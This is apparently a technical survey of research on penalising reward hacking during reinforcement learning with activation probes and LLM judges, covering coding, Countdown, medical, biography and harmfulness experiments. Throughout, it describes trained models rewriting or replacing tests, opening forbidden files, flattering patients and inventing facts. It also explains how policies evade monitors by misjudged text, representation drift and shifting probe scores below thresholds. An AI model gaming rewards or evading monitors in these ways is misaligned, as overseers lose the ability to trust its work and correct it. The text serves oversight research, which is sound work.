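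The HackTrace probe was trained on 133,009 labelled attempts. GPT-5.4 labelled most of them, and a rule labelled the rest. A positive label means that the code attempts a shortcut, even if the shortcut fails. In the part of the training data where the model can edit the tests, only 294 of the 11,003 shortcut attempts succeeded, so labels based on success would mark more than 10,000 of them as negative. Detectors trained on success labels ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65, often worse than guessing, while detectors trained on attempt labels reached 0.95 to 0.998.

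Jiang and colleagues used the read-only version for reinforcement learning. They trained the policy for 120 GRPO steps of eight rollouts each and tested it on 60 other problems. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed were cheats, and only 5–8% of attempts passed honestly. With λ at 2 or 10, cheats fell to 1–5% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose to 27–32% of attempts. Many honest passes still contained mistakes, but the share of attempts that also passed a set of hidden tests rose from 3–6% to about 16–19%.

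Cheating persisted at lower penalty weights, roughly as the arithmetic predicts. In these runs, half the training problems had a visible test that demanded a wrong answer, so only a shortcut could pass. At λ = 0.5, the cheating share was 81%, the same as with no penalty. The probe detected the cheats well, with an average score of 0.88, but a cheat that passed still earned a reward of 0.56, while a failure earned −0.08. At λ = 1, the cheating share was 30%.

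With longer training at λ = 1, the cheating share fell to 0% by steps 260–360. Cheats still earned slightly more than failures, so the difference between those two rewards does not explain the fall. Honest passes may explain it, because half the problems had correct tests, and on those an honest pass can raise the group's mean reward above a cheat's, as in the second example above. At λ = 0.5, a cheat in that example would stay above the mean, and cheating rose to 95% in the continued runs at that weight.

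The upper limit also appeared, with a self-report probe. This probe runs the model again on its finished code, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and reads the activation at the end. At λ = 10, its penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 2.0 late in training, twice the reward for passing, compared with 0.05 for HackTrace. The policy gradually stopped answering under the self-report penalty, with empty solutions rising from 41% of attempts at step 120 to 90% at step 360, when only 2% of attempts passed honestly. Under HackTrace 22% did, although one of its ten runs also ended with almost nothing but empty answers. The self-report probe's training labels were mainly at fault, since the same kind of probe trained on a more complete set kept honest passes at 26%.

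The result also held for a larger policy, Qwen3-14B, with a probe fitted to its own activations. Cheating fell from 96% to 4% of passing solutions, and honest passes rose from 4% to 38% of attempts. By step 120 the cheating share was zero, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.993 on the policy's own rollouts.

### Cheating that the policy discovers

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report the opposite result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, in three environments where it learns to hack without encouragement, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, a correct solution earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. The flaw is that a solution can replace the test-running function, which the prompt mentions only by name. According to their earlier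 post, *Steering RL Training* (2025), the untrained model tried this in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps without a penalty, 79% of its responses were hacks.

The first probe was trained on general examples of deception, with none from the coding environment. Each rollout that the probe scored above a threshold lost 3 points of reward. The policy still learned to hack in most runs and ended up slightly worse at coding than the untrained model.

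The size of the penalty explains much of this. On hacks from the coding environment, the probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the other responses. A successful hack therefore received an average reward of 0.5 + 3 − 0.51 × 3 = 1.97. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time at the point when hacking typically began, so they received roughly 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.096 × 3 = 1.26. Hacking therefore already had the higher average reward before the policy had learned anything about the probe.

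Monitor evasion then widened the gap. Wong and colleagues separate two forms of it by running the policy's text through both the trained model and the starting model. If the probe misses a hack even on the starting model's activations, the policy has found text that the probe misjudges. If the probe detects the hack on the starting model's activations but not on the trained model's, the cause is representation drift. In every run with the probe penalty, the policy first found text that the probe misjudged. Drift came only after hacking had become common, and it lowered scores by 0.24 on average.

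The drift is surprising because the score was detached, so no term in the update optimises for it. It was concentrated at layer 22, the monitored layer, and at nearby layer 18, which suggests it is more than a general side effect of training. The updates may strengthen whatever computation produced the low-scoring rollouts, and that computation may then lower the scores of other texts, but the experiment does not establish this. Goodfire avoided this risk by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model.

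Drift can also make a probe miss more hacks, even in a run where the policy's answers show nothing wrong. One policy trained with a very sensitive probe never learned to hack. The probe flagged about 60% of the policy's honest rollouts at the start of training and almost none by the end, and its scores drifted down by 0.2. On a fixed set of hacks from other runs, the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%.

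A probe trained on hacks from the coding environment did much better. Wong and colleagues collected the hacks from three unprotected runs, then repeated those runs with the new probe. Hacking did not break out in any of the repeats, and scores did not drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but scores drifted down by 0.32, at least as much as with the deception probe. It is worrying that the probe's stability depended on the seed, which mostly just changes the order of the training data.

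### Errors that a policy can learn

To test whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat the real probe and an LLM judge of equal or higher accuracy, both in suppressing hacking and in preserving coding ability.

Random errors are safer than systematic ones because the policy cannot learn to exploit them. Suppose 90% of hacks are of type A and 10% of type B, and a probe catches every A and no B. It catches 90% of hacks, the same share as a monitor that misses one in ten at random. The random monitor penalises both types 90% of the time, whatever the policy writes. The probe never penalises type B, so training shifts the policy towards B, and the share of hacks caught falls towards zero.

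Even when its errors are random, however, a weak monitor can still leave hacking with the higher reward. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack receives 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. By the same calculation, with a 70% accurate monitor, a hack receives 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65.

A policy can also learn to exploit the errors of judges that read the text. The accuracy of the main judge, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, fell by 43% during the first three runs against it. Three other judges, not used in that training, lost 30–34% on the same responses. More capable judges had scored about the same on a fixed test before training but lost less accuracy during it. The policy trained with the best of them solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% with the Qwen judge. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor predictor of how accurate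 it will remain when used as a reward.

### Stronger penalties, and dropping rollouts instead

Wong and colleagues varied how strongly the probe affected the reward by changing the weight, the threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the score. They summarise each set-up by the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Set-ups with a larger ratio had less hacking (r = −0.65) but also more downward drift (r = −0.24), though the second correlation is weak. With low weights or strict thresholds, the policy learned to hack despite an occasional penalty and did not need to evade the probe.

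The probe penalty can also be too strong. With a proportional penalty at twice the usual weight, the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution, and 40% of runs degenerated, meaning that the policy stopped solving problems and wrote worthless answers that scored low on the probe. The empty solutions in the self-report runs look like the same failure. Wong and colleagues count degenerate runs as hacked, which is sensible because the policy has not learned to solve the problems honestly.

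A developer can also drop flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalising them. For example, a group might contain one hack that the probe flags, one that it misses, and two honest failures. Without the probe, each hack would earn a reward of 1.

| Rollout | Reward with a penalty of 2 | Advantage | Advantage if the caught hack is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught hack | −1 | −1.41 | none |
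| Missed hack | 1 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

Dropping caught hacks means that training no longer discourages them, while missed hacks are reinforced as strongly as before. It also weakens the pressure on the policy to lower its probe scores, because flagged rollouts no longer contribute to the update. Consistent with both effects, dropping rollouts eliminated representation drift in the probe runs, but hacks that the probe misjudged from the start still spread. With an LLM judge, dropping rollouts brought no benefit.

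Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every true hack from training, 4 of 10 runs still learned to hack. They count a solution as a hack only if it replaces the tests and is also wrong. Rollouts that replaced the tests and still failed, or that replaced them alongside a correct solution, stayed in training and reinforced the habit. Jiang and colleagues' argument for labelling attempts applies here too. A penalty works better with narrow labels than dropping does, because it also pushes the policy away from behaviour that resembles the labelled hacks. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on true labels kept hacking near zero, while hacking rose to 0.9% when the same rollouts were dropped.

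Dropping many rollouts also shrinks the batch. In one run described in that post, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts, and the few hacks it missed then had a large influence on the remaining batch.

### Making honest work pay

The second group in the penalty example suggests another defence: giving the policy problems it can solve. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model succeeded on 20%, 38% and 49% of attempts. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest set learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

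Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, isolated the same cause more directly. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the test code, without prompting them to use it. For about ten steps both models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new tests. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. On easier problems Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could count in each update, which reduces the reward for honest work without changing the problems. Cheating returned sooner with each lower limit.

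Their remedy needs no examples of cheating code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut and the other not, and took the difference of means of the activations for 60 of them. The resulting concept direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51–0.57. During training they project each rollout's activation onto the direction, giving a score s, and compare it with the rest of its group:

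z = (s − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

r′ = r − α · max(z, 0)

GRPO then computes the advantages from r′. For example, suppose that one of four rollouts solves the problem honestly and earns 3.5, one cheats and earns 3.5, and two fail honestly and earn 0.5. If the cheat scores 3 on the direction and the others score 0, the cheat's z is 1.73. With α = 2, the value Wu and Tang used, its reward falls to 0.04, below that of the honest failures. Because of the max, a low score never earns a bonus, so the policy gains nothing by lowering it further.

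Wu and Tang report that this suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the shortcut direction from activations during generation. They say they read the activation at the prompt's last token, but this cannot be right, because that activation is identical for every rollout of a prompt and would make every z zero. The method works only if they read the activation from the response.

When each rollout is scored relative to its group, the penalty falls only on rollouts that score above the group's average. If every rollout cheats, the rest keep their full reward, and if every rollout is honest, some still lose points. Jiang and colleagues tried a similar rescaling with their self-report probe, but the model still increasingly gave empty answers. In the three runs they continued longest, honest passes fell to 3% of attempts.

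### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from coding to two tasks where a program cannot check the answer. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced hard prompts with easier ones. They also dropped flagged rollouts when using a probe and switched to a more capable model when using a judge.

In the medical environment, each patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The policy learned to agree with patients even though honest answers earn more. The first probe had no effect. The improved set-up cut sycophantic answers by 22 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the flawed reward, but lowered accuracy by about one point. The improved judge cut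 sycophantic answers by 23 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

The probe's success here is surprising because it was a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.65. At the original threshold, it caught 18% of sycophantic answers. The new threshold raised this to 75%, but the probe then also flagged 48% of the other answers. Discarding that many non-sycophantic answers did little harm, probably because the rest included enough good answers to learn from.

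In the biography environment, the reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and the policy learned to fill its paragraphs with invented facts. The improved probe reduced the share of such responses by only 9 percentage points, while the improved judge reduced it by 86 points and eliminated the problem. Wikipedia supported 11% of claims with the probe, the same as with no monitor, compared with 32% with the judge and 23% for the untrained model.

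The probe failed because it missed most of the hacks that emerged during training. It caught only about 30% of them, compared with 68% of the examples in a fixed test set. Goodfire's probes were much more accurate and were trained on the policy model's own claims, whereas this one was trained on a general set of hallucinations and had an AUC of 0.68. Goodfire also rewarded the policy for repairing individual claims, while the biography reward encouraged it to invent more of them.

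### Why the results differ

The nominal penalties in the two main coding studies are similar, but multiplying each by how strongly the probe responds to a typical cheat gives different values.

| Runs | Rollouts per run | What the probe learned from | Average penalty for a cheat, as a share of the reward for passing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, λ = 0.5 | 960 | Attempts by the same model in the same environment | 0.44 | 81% of passes were cheats |
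| Jiang and colleagues, λ = 1 | 960 | The same | 0.89 | 30%, falling to 0% with longer training |
| Jiang and colleagues, λ = 2 | 960 | The same | About 1.8 | 2–3% |
| Wong and colleagues, deception probe | 102,400 | Deception in unrelated texts | 0.51 | Most runs learned to hack |
| Wong and colleagues, probe from the same environment | 102,400 | Hacks from three earlier runs | About 0.9 | Hacking suppressed, but with drift on new seeds |

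The deception probe's effective penalty was close to that of HackTrace at λ = 0.5, and both failed. This probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Wong and colleagues used the probe from the same environment only with their medium-difficulty problems, which made its test easier in one respect.

The amount of optimisation also differs by a factor of about a hundred. A policy that writes 100,000 solutions has far more chances to find one that the probe misjudges than a policy that writes 1,000. Jiang and colleagues continued some runs to 2,880 rollouts without seeing their probe fail, but that is still a short test by comparison. Their KL penalty was a hundred times stronger than Wong and colleagues', but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because cheating stayed at 3% when Jiang and colleagues cut the penalty to a thousandth of its usual value. The choice of reader model doesn't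 explain the difference either, since both studies read the current policy.

*Steering RL Training* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the later study, because the same team used the same model and nearly the same coding environment. A linear probe used as a penalty held the hacking rate at 0% in every run, even though it was only about 80% accurate during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors did worse, and the model learned to hack in one of its runs, whereas the later study found the reverse.

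Chance is probably a large part of the explanation. The post used three seeds per method and 200 steps, while the later study used ten seeds and 400 steps. If half of all runs with a given probe eventually began hacking, three runs would all stay free of hacking one time in eight. The 2025 result most resembles the later study's result with its probe from the same environment, which also kept hacking down. The later probes were more elaborate because the simpler designs Wong and colleagues tried first were easy to evade as responses grew longer. The early success therefore does not show that linear probes are more robust.

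### Whether the penalty needs a probe

Most of the hacks in these experiments are visible in the code. Jiang and colleagues compared HackTrace with classifiers that don't use activations. One of these, based on word frequencies, failed badly as a penalty. By step 240 its AUC on the policy's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions in the later part of training were cheats. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of those cheats.

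Another classifier used 22 simple features of the program and the test file, such as whether the expected outputs appear in the code. It remained effective between steps 140 and 240, when only 1.2% of passing solutions were cheats and 33% of attempts passed honestly. For the best version of HackTrace, these figures were 0.5% and 25%. The word-frequency result shows that a policy can evade a text classifier more easily than a probe, but a small set of well-chosen rules about the text worked about as well as the probe.

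In a small arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to evaluate sums, and a faulty checker also accepted one particular wrong answer, which the prompt displayed as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the policy was copying that number every time. A linear probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but a one-line program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time. The probe also gave almost no early warning, with an AUC of 0.57 before the model had written anything. When the checker required several lines of working, the policy did not learn to disguise the copied answer with fake steps, because it almost never produced such an answer by chance and training had almost nothing to reinforce. Its honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. These were single runs of a very small model, and a stronger policy might well learn to disguise the copying.

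## Putting a probe score in the loss

In all the penalty runs so far, the probe score was detached and entered through the reward. A developer can also add the score to the loss and differentiate through it:

L = L_task + λ · s(h)

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss and s(h) is the attached score. The probe's weights stay fixed during the update. An attached score gives the optimiser much more information than a reward, which is one number for a whole rollout. The gradient of the attached score gives a direction of change for thousands of activation entries at every token.

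### The second gradient term

Suppose the policy writes its own texts and the penalty is their average score:

Ω = Σ π(y|x) · s(y)

If the score is detached, only π depends on the weights. If it is attached, both factors do, and the product rule gives two sums:

∇Ω = Σ s(y) · ∇π(y|x) + Σ π(y|x) · ∇s(y) = E[ s · ∇ log π ] + E[ ∇s ]

E[ s · ∇ log π ] is the policy gradient from the reward derivation, and it makes high-scoring texts rarer. E[ ∇s ] keeps each text as it is and changes its score. For a linear probe, s = σ(w·h + b), and the chain rule gives

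∇s = s(1 − s) · Jᵀw

where J contains the derivatives of the activation's entries with respect to the model's weights. The update therefore changes whichever weights move h against w fastest. The factor s(1 − s) is the slope of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a score of 0.99, so the texts that the probe detects most confidently would get almost no correction. The penalties described below avoid this by using the raw score u = w·h + b, either in a hinge, max(0, 1 + u), or in the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵘ). Both have a slope close to 1 when u is large.

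In practice, many loss penalties use only E[ ∇s ]. The trainer samples texts, treats their tokens as fixed and differentiates the scores. This can still change behaviour, because the activations that the penalty changes also affect the model's next-token probabilities. However, the update does not directly make high-scoring texts less likely.

### Two ways to bring the penalty to zero

Suppose that just before a coding model writes its answer, its activation is (a, b). The first entry is the strength of a plan to cheat, and the probe reads only that entry. Later layers turn either entry into code that passes the tests, so the expected task reward is a + b. Training starts at (1, 0), where the model always cheats, with the loss

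L = ½(1 − a − b)² + λ · max(0, a)

The penalty lowers a. Once a + b drops below 1, the task part of the loss pushes both entries up equally, so b grows while a continues to fall. With λ = 0.1 and small steps, the task reward never drops below 0.95, and training ends at (0, 1) with zero penalty.

Whether the model still cheats depends on what b represents. If b is a second way of encoding the plan to cheat, the representation has rotated by 90 degrees and the model cheats exactly as before. If b is a plan to solve the problem honestly, the model has stopped cheating. The loss and all its gradients are the same in both cases.

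When both alternatives exist, the one that later layers respond to more strongly grows faster. If they respond twice as strongly to the re-encoded plan as to the honest one, training ends with 80% of the task reward coming from cheating and 20% from honest work. If neither alternative exists, the penalty directly opposes the task loss, and *a* settles at 1 − λ. A penalty of λ = 0.1 would then leave 90% of the cheating in place and visible to the probe.

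*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay that favours using interpretability in training, predicts that a model penalised along a single direction will usually re-encode its plan rather than abandon it. A behaviour such as reward hacking depends on large circuits that take many updates to change, while gradient descent can easily rotate one representation slightly. Goodfire's *intentional design* likewise includes the principle of not working against what the model would learn through gradient descent. Nanda reasons from the same picture but is more hopeful, concluding that if the model has an acceptable way to do well on the task, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning that alternative.

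An even simpler way to evade a probe is to shift every activation by the same amount. Suppose cheating code has a raw score of 2, honest code has a raw score of −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. A shift that lowers every score by 3 gives −1 and −5. Neither score triggers the alarm, but the AUC is still 1 because all cheating code scores above all honest code.

### Rewards against loss penalties in a coding environment

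In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu put the same monitors into the reward in some runs and the loss in others. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on programming-contest problems with a flawed test runner. A solution can pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by ending the process before the checks run, or by altering the test report. The prompt describes all three exploits and forbids them. Before this training, the model used an exploit in 5 of 1,995 responses. A released version trained for 360 steps with ordinary reinforcement learning used one in about half.

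Their main monitor is a small transformer that reads the activations at layer 11 up to the current token and compresses them into 128 numbers. They trained it to predict the next set of 128 numbers from the current set, and to use the first number in each set to mark tokens where the model commits to an exploit or writes one. The training texts came from Claude Sonnet 5 and the activations from the untrained GPT-OSS-20B, so they needed no examples of GPT-OSS-20B itself cheating.

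A response earns up to 1 point for its format and 4 for passing the tests. In the reward version, each flagged token loses 4 points, and a response with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens also loses its points for passing. The loss version keeps the rewards unchanged but adds a penalty on the raw scores of flagged tokens and sends the gradient through the frozen monitor into the model.

Each version ran for 720 steps with three random seeds. With the penalty in the reward, hacking stayed near zero in every run for both the main monitor and an ordinary linear probe, and the policies solved more problems without hacking than policies trained with no monitor. A difference-of-means direction failed as a reward. It flagged ordinary text as well as hacking, and the run stopped at step 90 after the reward had fallen to zero.

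With the penalty in the loss, hacking eventually emerged in 10 of 12 runs. The main monitor suppressed it for about 300 steps, then failed in all three seeds. The linear probe and the difference of means also failed in all three. A variant of the main monitor with a different output layer suppressed hacking until the end of the run in two of three seeds.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran 553 labelled responses, 278 of them hacks, through the trained models. The monitors still flagged nearly every hack after training with the reward, but flagged none after training with the loss penalty, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low. The main monitor's scores still separated hacks from other text, with a token-level AUC of at least 0.992. The scores had dropped below the alarm threshold but kept almost the same order, much as in the shift example. A lower threshold might have let the monitor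 flag hacks again, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this during training.

However, the two versions differ in more than the path of the gradient. In the loss version, a cheat that passed the tests still earned its full 4 points, so reinforcement learning kept teaching the model to cheat while the penalty only pushed activations toward lower scores. The penalty also applied only to tokens above a threshold, so the model could avoid it by moving a score just below that threshold. The failures therefore show that a loss penalty is a poor substitute for lowering the reward, but not what happens when a developer lowers the reward and attaches the score as well.

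### Attaching the score to a reward penalty

Fel and colleagues tested that combination by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open Alibaba model, on Countdown puzzles with GRPO. The model reads the numbers from one file and submits arithmetic expressions. A second file contains the target, but the prompt forbids opening it and gives only a range for the target. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones, whether or not the model has opened the second file.

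Each rollout's score is its highest token score at layer 19, measured relative to 31 other rollouts for the same puzzle. One version subtracted the detached score from the reward. Another also let gradients flow through the score, which gives both gradient terms according to the paper's formula. A third took the score from a larger frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. The baselines were ordinary GRPO, a random direction in place of the concept direction, and dropping every rollout that peeked.

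Under ordinary GRPO, peeking rose from about 15% of rollouts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The random direction had no effect, and dropping the peeking rollouts worked in only one of three seeds. All versions with a real concept direction nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates and ended with 96–98% honest solutions, averaged over three seeds. Calling these solutions "honest" overstates the result, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a policy could learn that without opening the file.

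Attaching the score did not weaken control of behaviour, but it damaged the probe. On a fixed set of rollouts, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the other versions it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

This makes the unchanged reward the more likely cause of the hacking in the GPT-OSS-20B runs, although those runs also had more updates in which to fail. The Countdown policies produced more rollouts in total, however, because they generated 512 per update.

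The improvement carried over to a game that the policies had never trained on. On 512 chess puzzles where a forbidden file contained the best move, the untrained model peeked at the file 30% of the time and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked 99% of the time. All versions with a concept direction peeked in at most 0.4% of puzzles. Honest solutions rose to between 48% and 60% when the policy supplied the activations and to 71% with the frozen reader. The frozen reader was also a different and larger model, so freezing may not explain the higher score.

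### A probe as the only signal against harmful answers

In coding and Countdown, the task reward still specified what the model should do. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* removes the task reward and trains only on an attached probe score, with a KL penalty on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's abilities. Libon and colleagues used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed.

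The probe was trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each of 50 steps, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the loss is the average of max(0, 1 + u) over the answer tokens, where u is the probe's raw score for a token. A token with a raw score of 2 has a loss of 3, and a token at −1 or below has a loss of 0.

With a frozen probe, this loss fell to zero while the answers remained harmful. On StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully an answer carries out a harmful request, every model stayed above 0.40. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had both shifted across the probe's boundary and were still easy to tell apart. The hinge loss probably encourages this shift, because its gradient with respect to the activation is w for every token whose score is still above −1, whatever the token means.

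When Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every step, the answers became less harmful. They also tried 16 probes on non-linear features, flagging a token if any probe flagged it. This reduced harmfulness more than a single linear probe did, with similar general ability. On Mistral, the method balanced safety and ability better than DPO when data was scarce, and about as well with 5,000 pairs of answers.

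Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' answers to harmful prompts, and many answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This is unsurprising, because a probe penalty discourages certain activations without specifying a good answer. One advantage is that removing the refusal direction changed these models' harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, while it raised the ordinary Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

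The same method produced better text when it targeted dishonesty. Qwen3-14B trained for 30 steps against probes for instructed lying. Its honesty score on a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, and to 0.75 with several linear probes per layer. The answers stayed coherent. For example, the trained model disputed the premise when asked to prove that the *T. rex* never existed.

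### The same setting with a detached score

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two models, data and KL penalty, and compared the updated, attached probe with a detached reward. The reward uses a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, computed on a frozen copy of the starting model. It penalizes each token for the harm that follows it, giving less weight to harm further ahead. They selected checkpoints that kept 95% of the starting model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

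| Model | Training signal | Harmfulness | Harmfulness when the answer is forced to begin compliantly | Safe questions answered | AUC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Updated probe in the loss | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
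| Llama | Updated probe in the loss | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen-copy reward almost eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe usable, but it made the models more cautious. On safe questions not used to choose checkpoints, Mistral answered 67%, compared with 91% when trained with the updated probe. Each configuration was run with a single seed.

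The two methods differ in the direction, the reader model and the path of the gradient, but further runs help to separate these.

- Attaching the score is what damaged the original probe. After 50 updates its AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the probe used in training was fixed or updated. When the same probe served as a detached reward, the AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added an attached penalty to an otherwise unchanged run, the AUC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.
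- The difference-of-means direction accounts for much of the drop in harmfulness. With probes in its place, also on the frozen copy, harmfulness under a forced compliant opening was between 0.31 and 0.44.
- Freezing the reader made little difference over 50 updates. A difference of means on the current policy, refitted after each update, gave nearly the same harmfulness and the same AUC for the original probe.

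These runs also confirm that a fixed attached probe fails. Harmfulness stalled between 0.53 and 0.62 with a fixed probe and fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 with an updated one. But by then, the models trained with the updated probe answered only 36–52% of the safe questions, which is why the selected checkpoints in the table show weaker results. The original probe's AUC also dropped, which shows that the activations did more than shift uniformly, as that would have left the AUC unchanged.

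Longer training made both methods worse. After 400 updates with an attached score, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Activations also grew so large that many tokens exceeded a size limit above which the training code ignored them, so the penalty no longer applied to them. With the frozen-copy reward, the original probe's AUC stayed high, at 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. But the policy scored well by producing useless text, either long moralising monologues or chains of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe questions.

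### Retraining the probe while the model trains

In the two-entry example, a fixed probe cannot respond when the cheating plan moves from a to b. A developer can refit the probe by running the original labelled texts through the current model. This separates two cases that the loss alone does not distinguish. If b now encodes cheating, the new probe reads b and the penalty applies to it, but if b encodes honest work, nothing in the labels would lead the probe to penalise it.

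Libon and colleagues reused the same labelled answers throughout, so retraining the probe required extra computation but no new labels. Retraining worked about equally well from the previous probe's weights and from scratch. In both cases, the probe's direction rotated by up to 90 degrees during training. The model was changing how it encoded harmfulness, and the penalty changed its behaviour because retraining kept the probe aligned with the new encoding.

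Researchers have trained models against continually updated classifiers for much longer, mainly to make decisions fairer. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict race from the first network's internal representation. The two train together:

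- The adversary minimises its own prediction error, L_adv.
- The first network minimises L_task − λ · L_adv, so it gains when the adversary does badly.

The adversary soon did no better than chance (49.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing). But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the first network, a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data, predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. Across four combinations of task and attribute, including age and gender, new classifiers reached between 56.0% and 63.1%, compared with 59.4–71.5% without an adversary. Restarting the adversary from new random weights every few passes did not help. Five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

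This was a failure for fairness, where the aim was to remove the information, but it is mildly reassuring for monitoring, because a concept can survive even training designed to erase it. The experiment also shows why a low score from the probe used in training is poor evidence that the concept has gone. Testing that requires a new classifier, trained after the model has stopped changing.

Nanda is more worried about retrained probes than frozen ones. Training against a frozen probe probably leaves the concept readable by some other probe, but training against a retrained probe keeps removing whichever encoding is currently easiest to read. Nanda expects retraining to make the method more effective, but also to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all. A commenter on the post replied that a model that has so far moved a concept from one linear direction to another will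 probably keep doing so. The commenter added that a constantly updated probe keeps supplying a valid gradient, which reduces the incentive to move the concept at all. Nanda answered that continued retraining puts far more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

The runs so far support the commenter's view, but they are short. Refitted probes could still read harmfulness in Libon and colleagues' models after 50 updates, and in Fel and colleagues' Mistral after 400. Wehner and Fritz, who put a toxicity probe in the loss of supervised fine-tuning, also hold that a probe can be relied on afterwards only if it can be retrained. The only sign of the damage Nanda predicts is that harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers when Libon and colleagues refitted the probe from scratch after every update.

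## Losses on what a decision relies on and on whole activations

The penalties described so far are meant to reduce how much of a concept appears in a model's text or activations. For some concepts this would do harm. For example, a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so training that removed the concept of harmfulness from its activations would also remove its basis for refusing.

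### Containing a concept and relying on it

Fel and colleagues distinguish expression, the presence of a concept in a model's outputs or activations, from reliance, the concept's effect on a decision. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb relies on the concept of harm without expressing harm in its answer. The screening model from the first section is allowed to express gender but must not rely on it.

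A judge that reads text can measure what a model's outputs express, but not what its decisions rely on. For example, it can find a mention of gender in a résumé but can't determine how that mention affects a screening model's score. Fel and colleagues conclude that only the screening model's own computation can reveal that effect. A developer could also change the name on the résumé and run the model again, but that works only for concepts that are easy to edit in the text. It is much harder to rewrite a conversation so that the only change is how strongly it encourages the model to agree.

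### The reliance penalty

To penalise reliance, a developer splits the model at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point form the encoder, which computes the activation h. The layers after it form the readout g, which turns h into one number, such as the screener's score. For a concept direction v of length 1, the loss is

L = L_task + λ · E[ (∇g(h)·v)² ]

Here ∇g(h) is the derivative of the readout with respect to the activation, so ∇g(h)·v is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along the concept direction. Squaring this rate penalises both positive and negative values. Training requires differentiating this derivative, which takes a second backward pass and a few extra lines of code.

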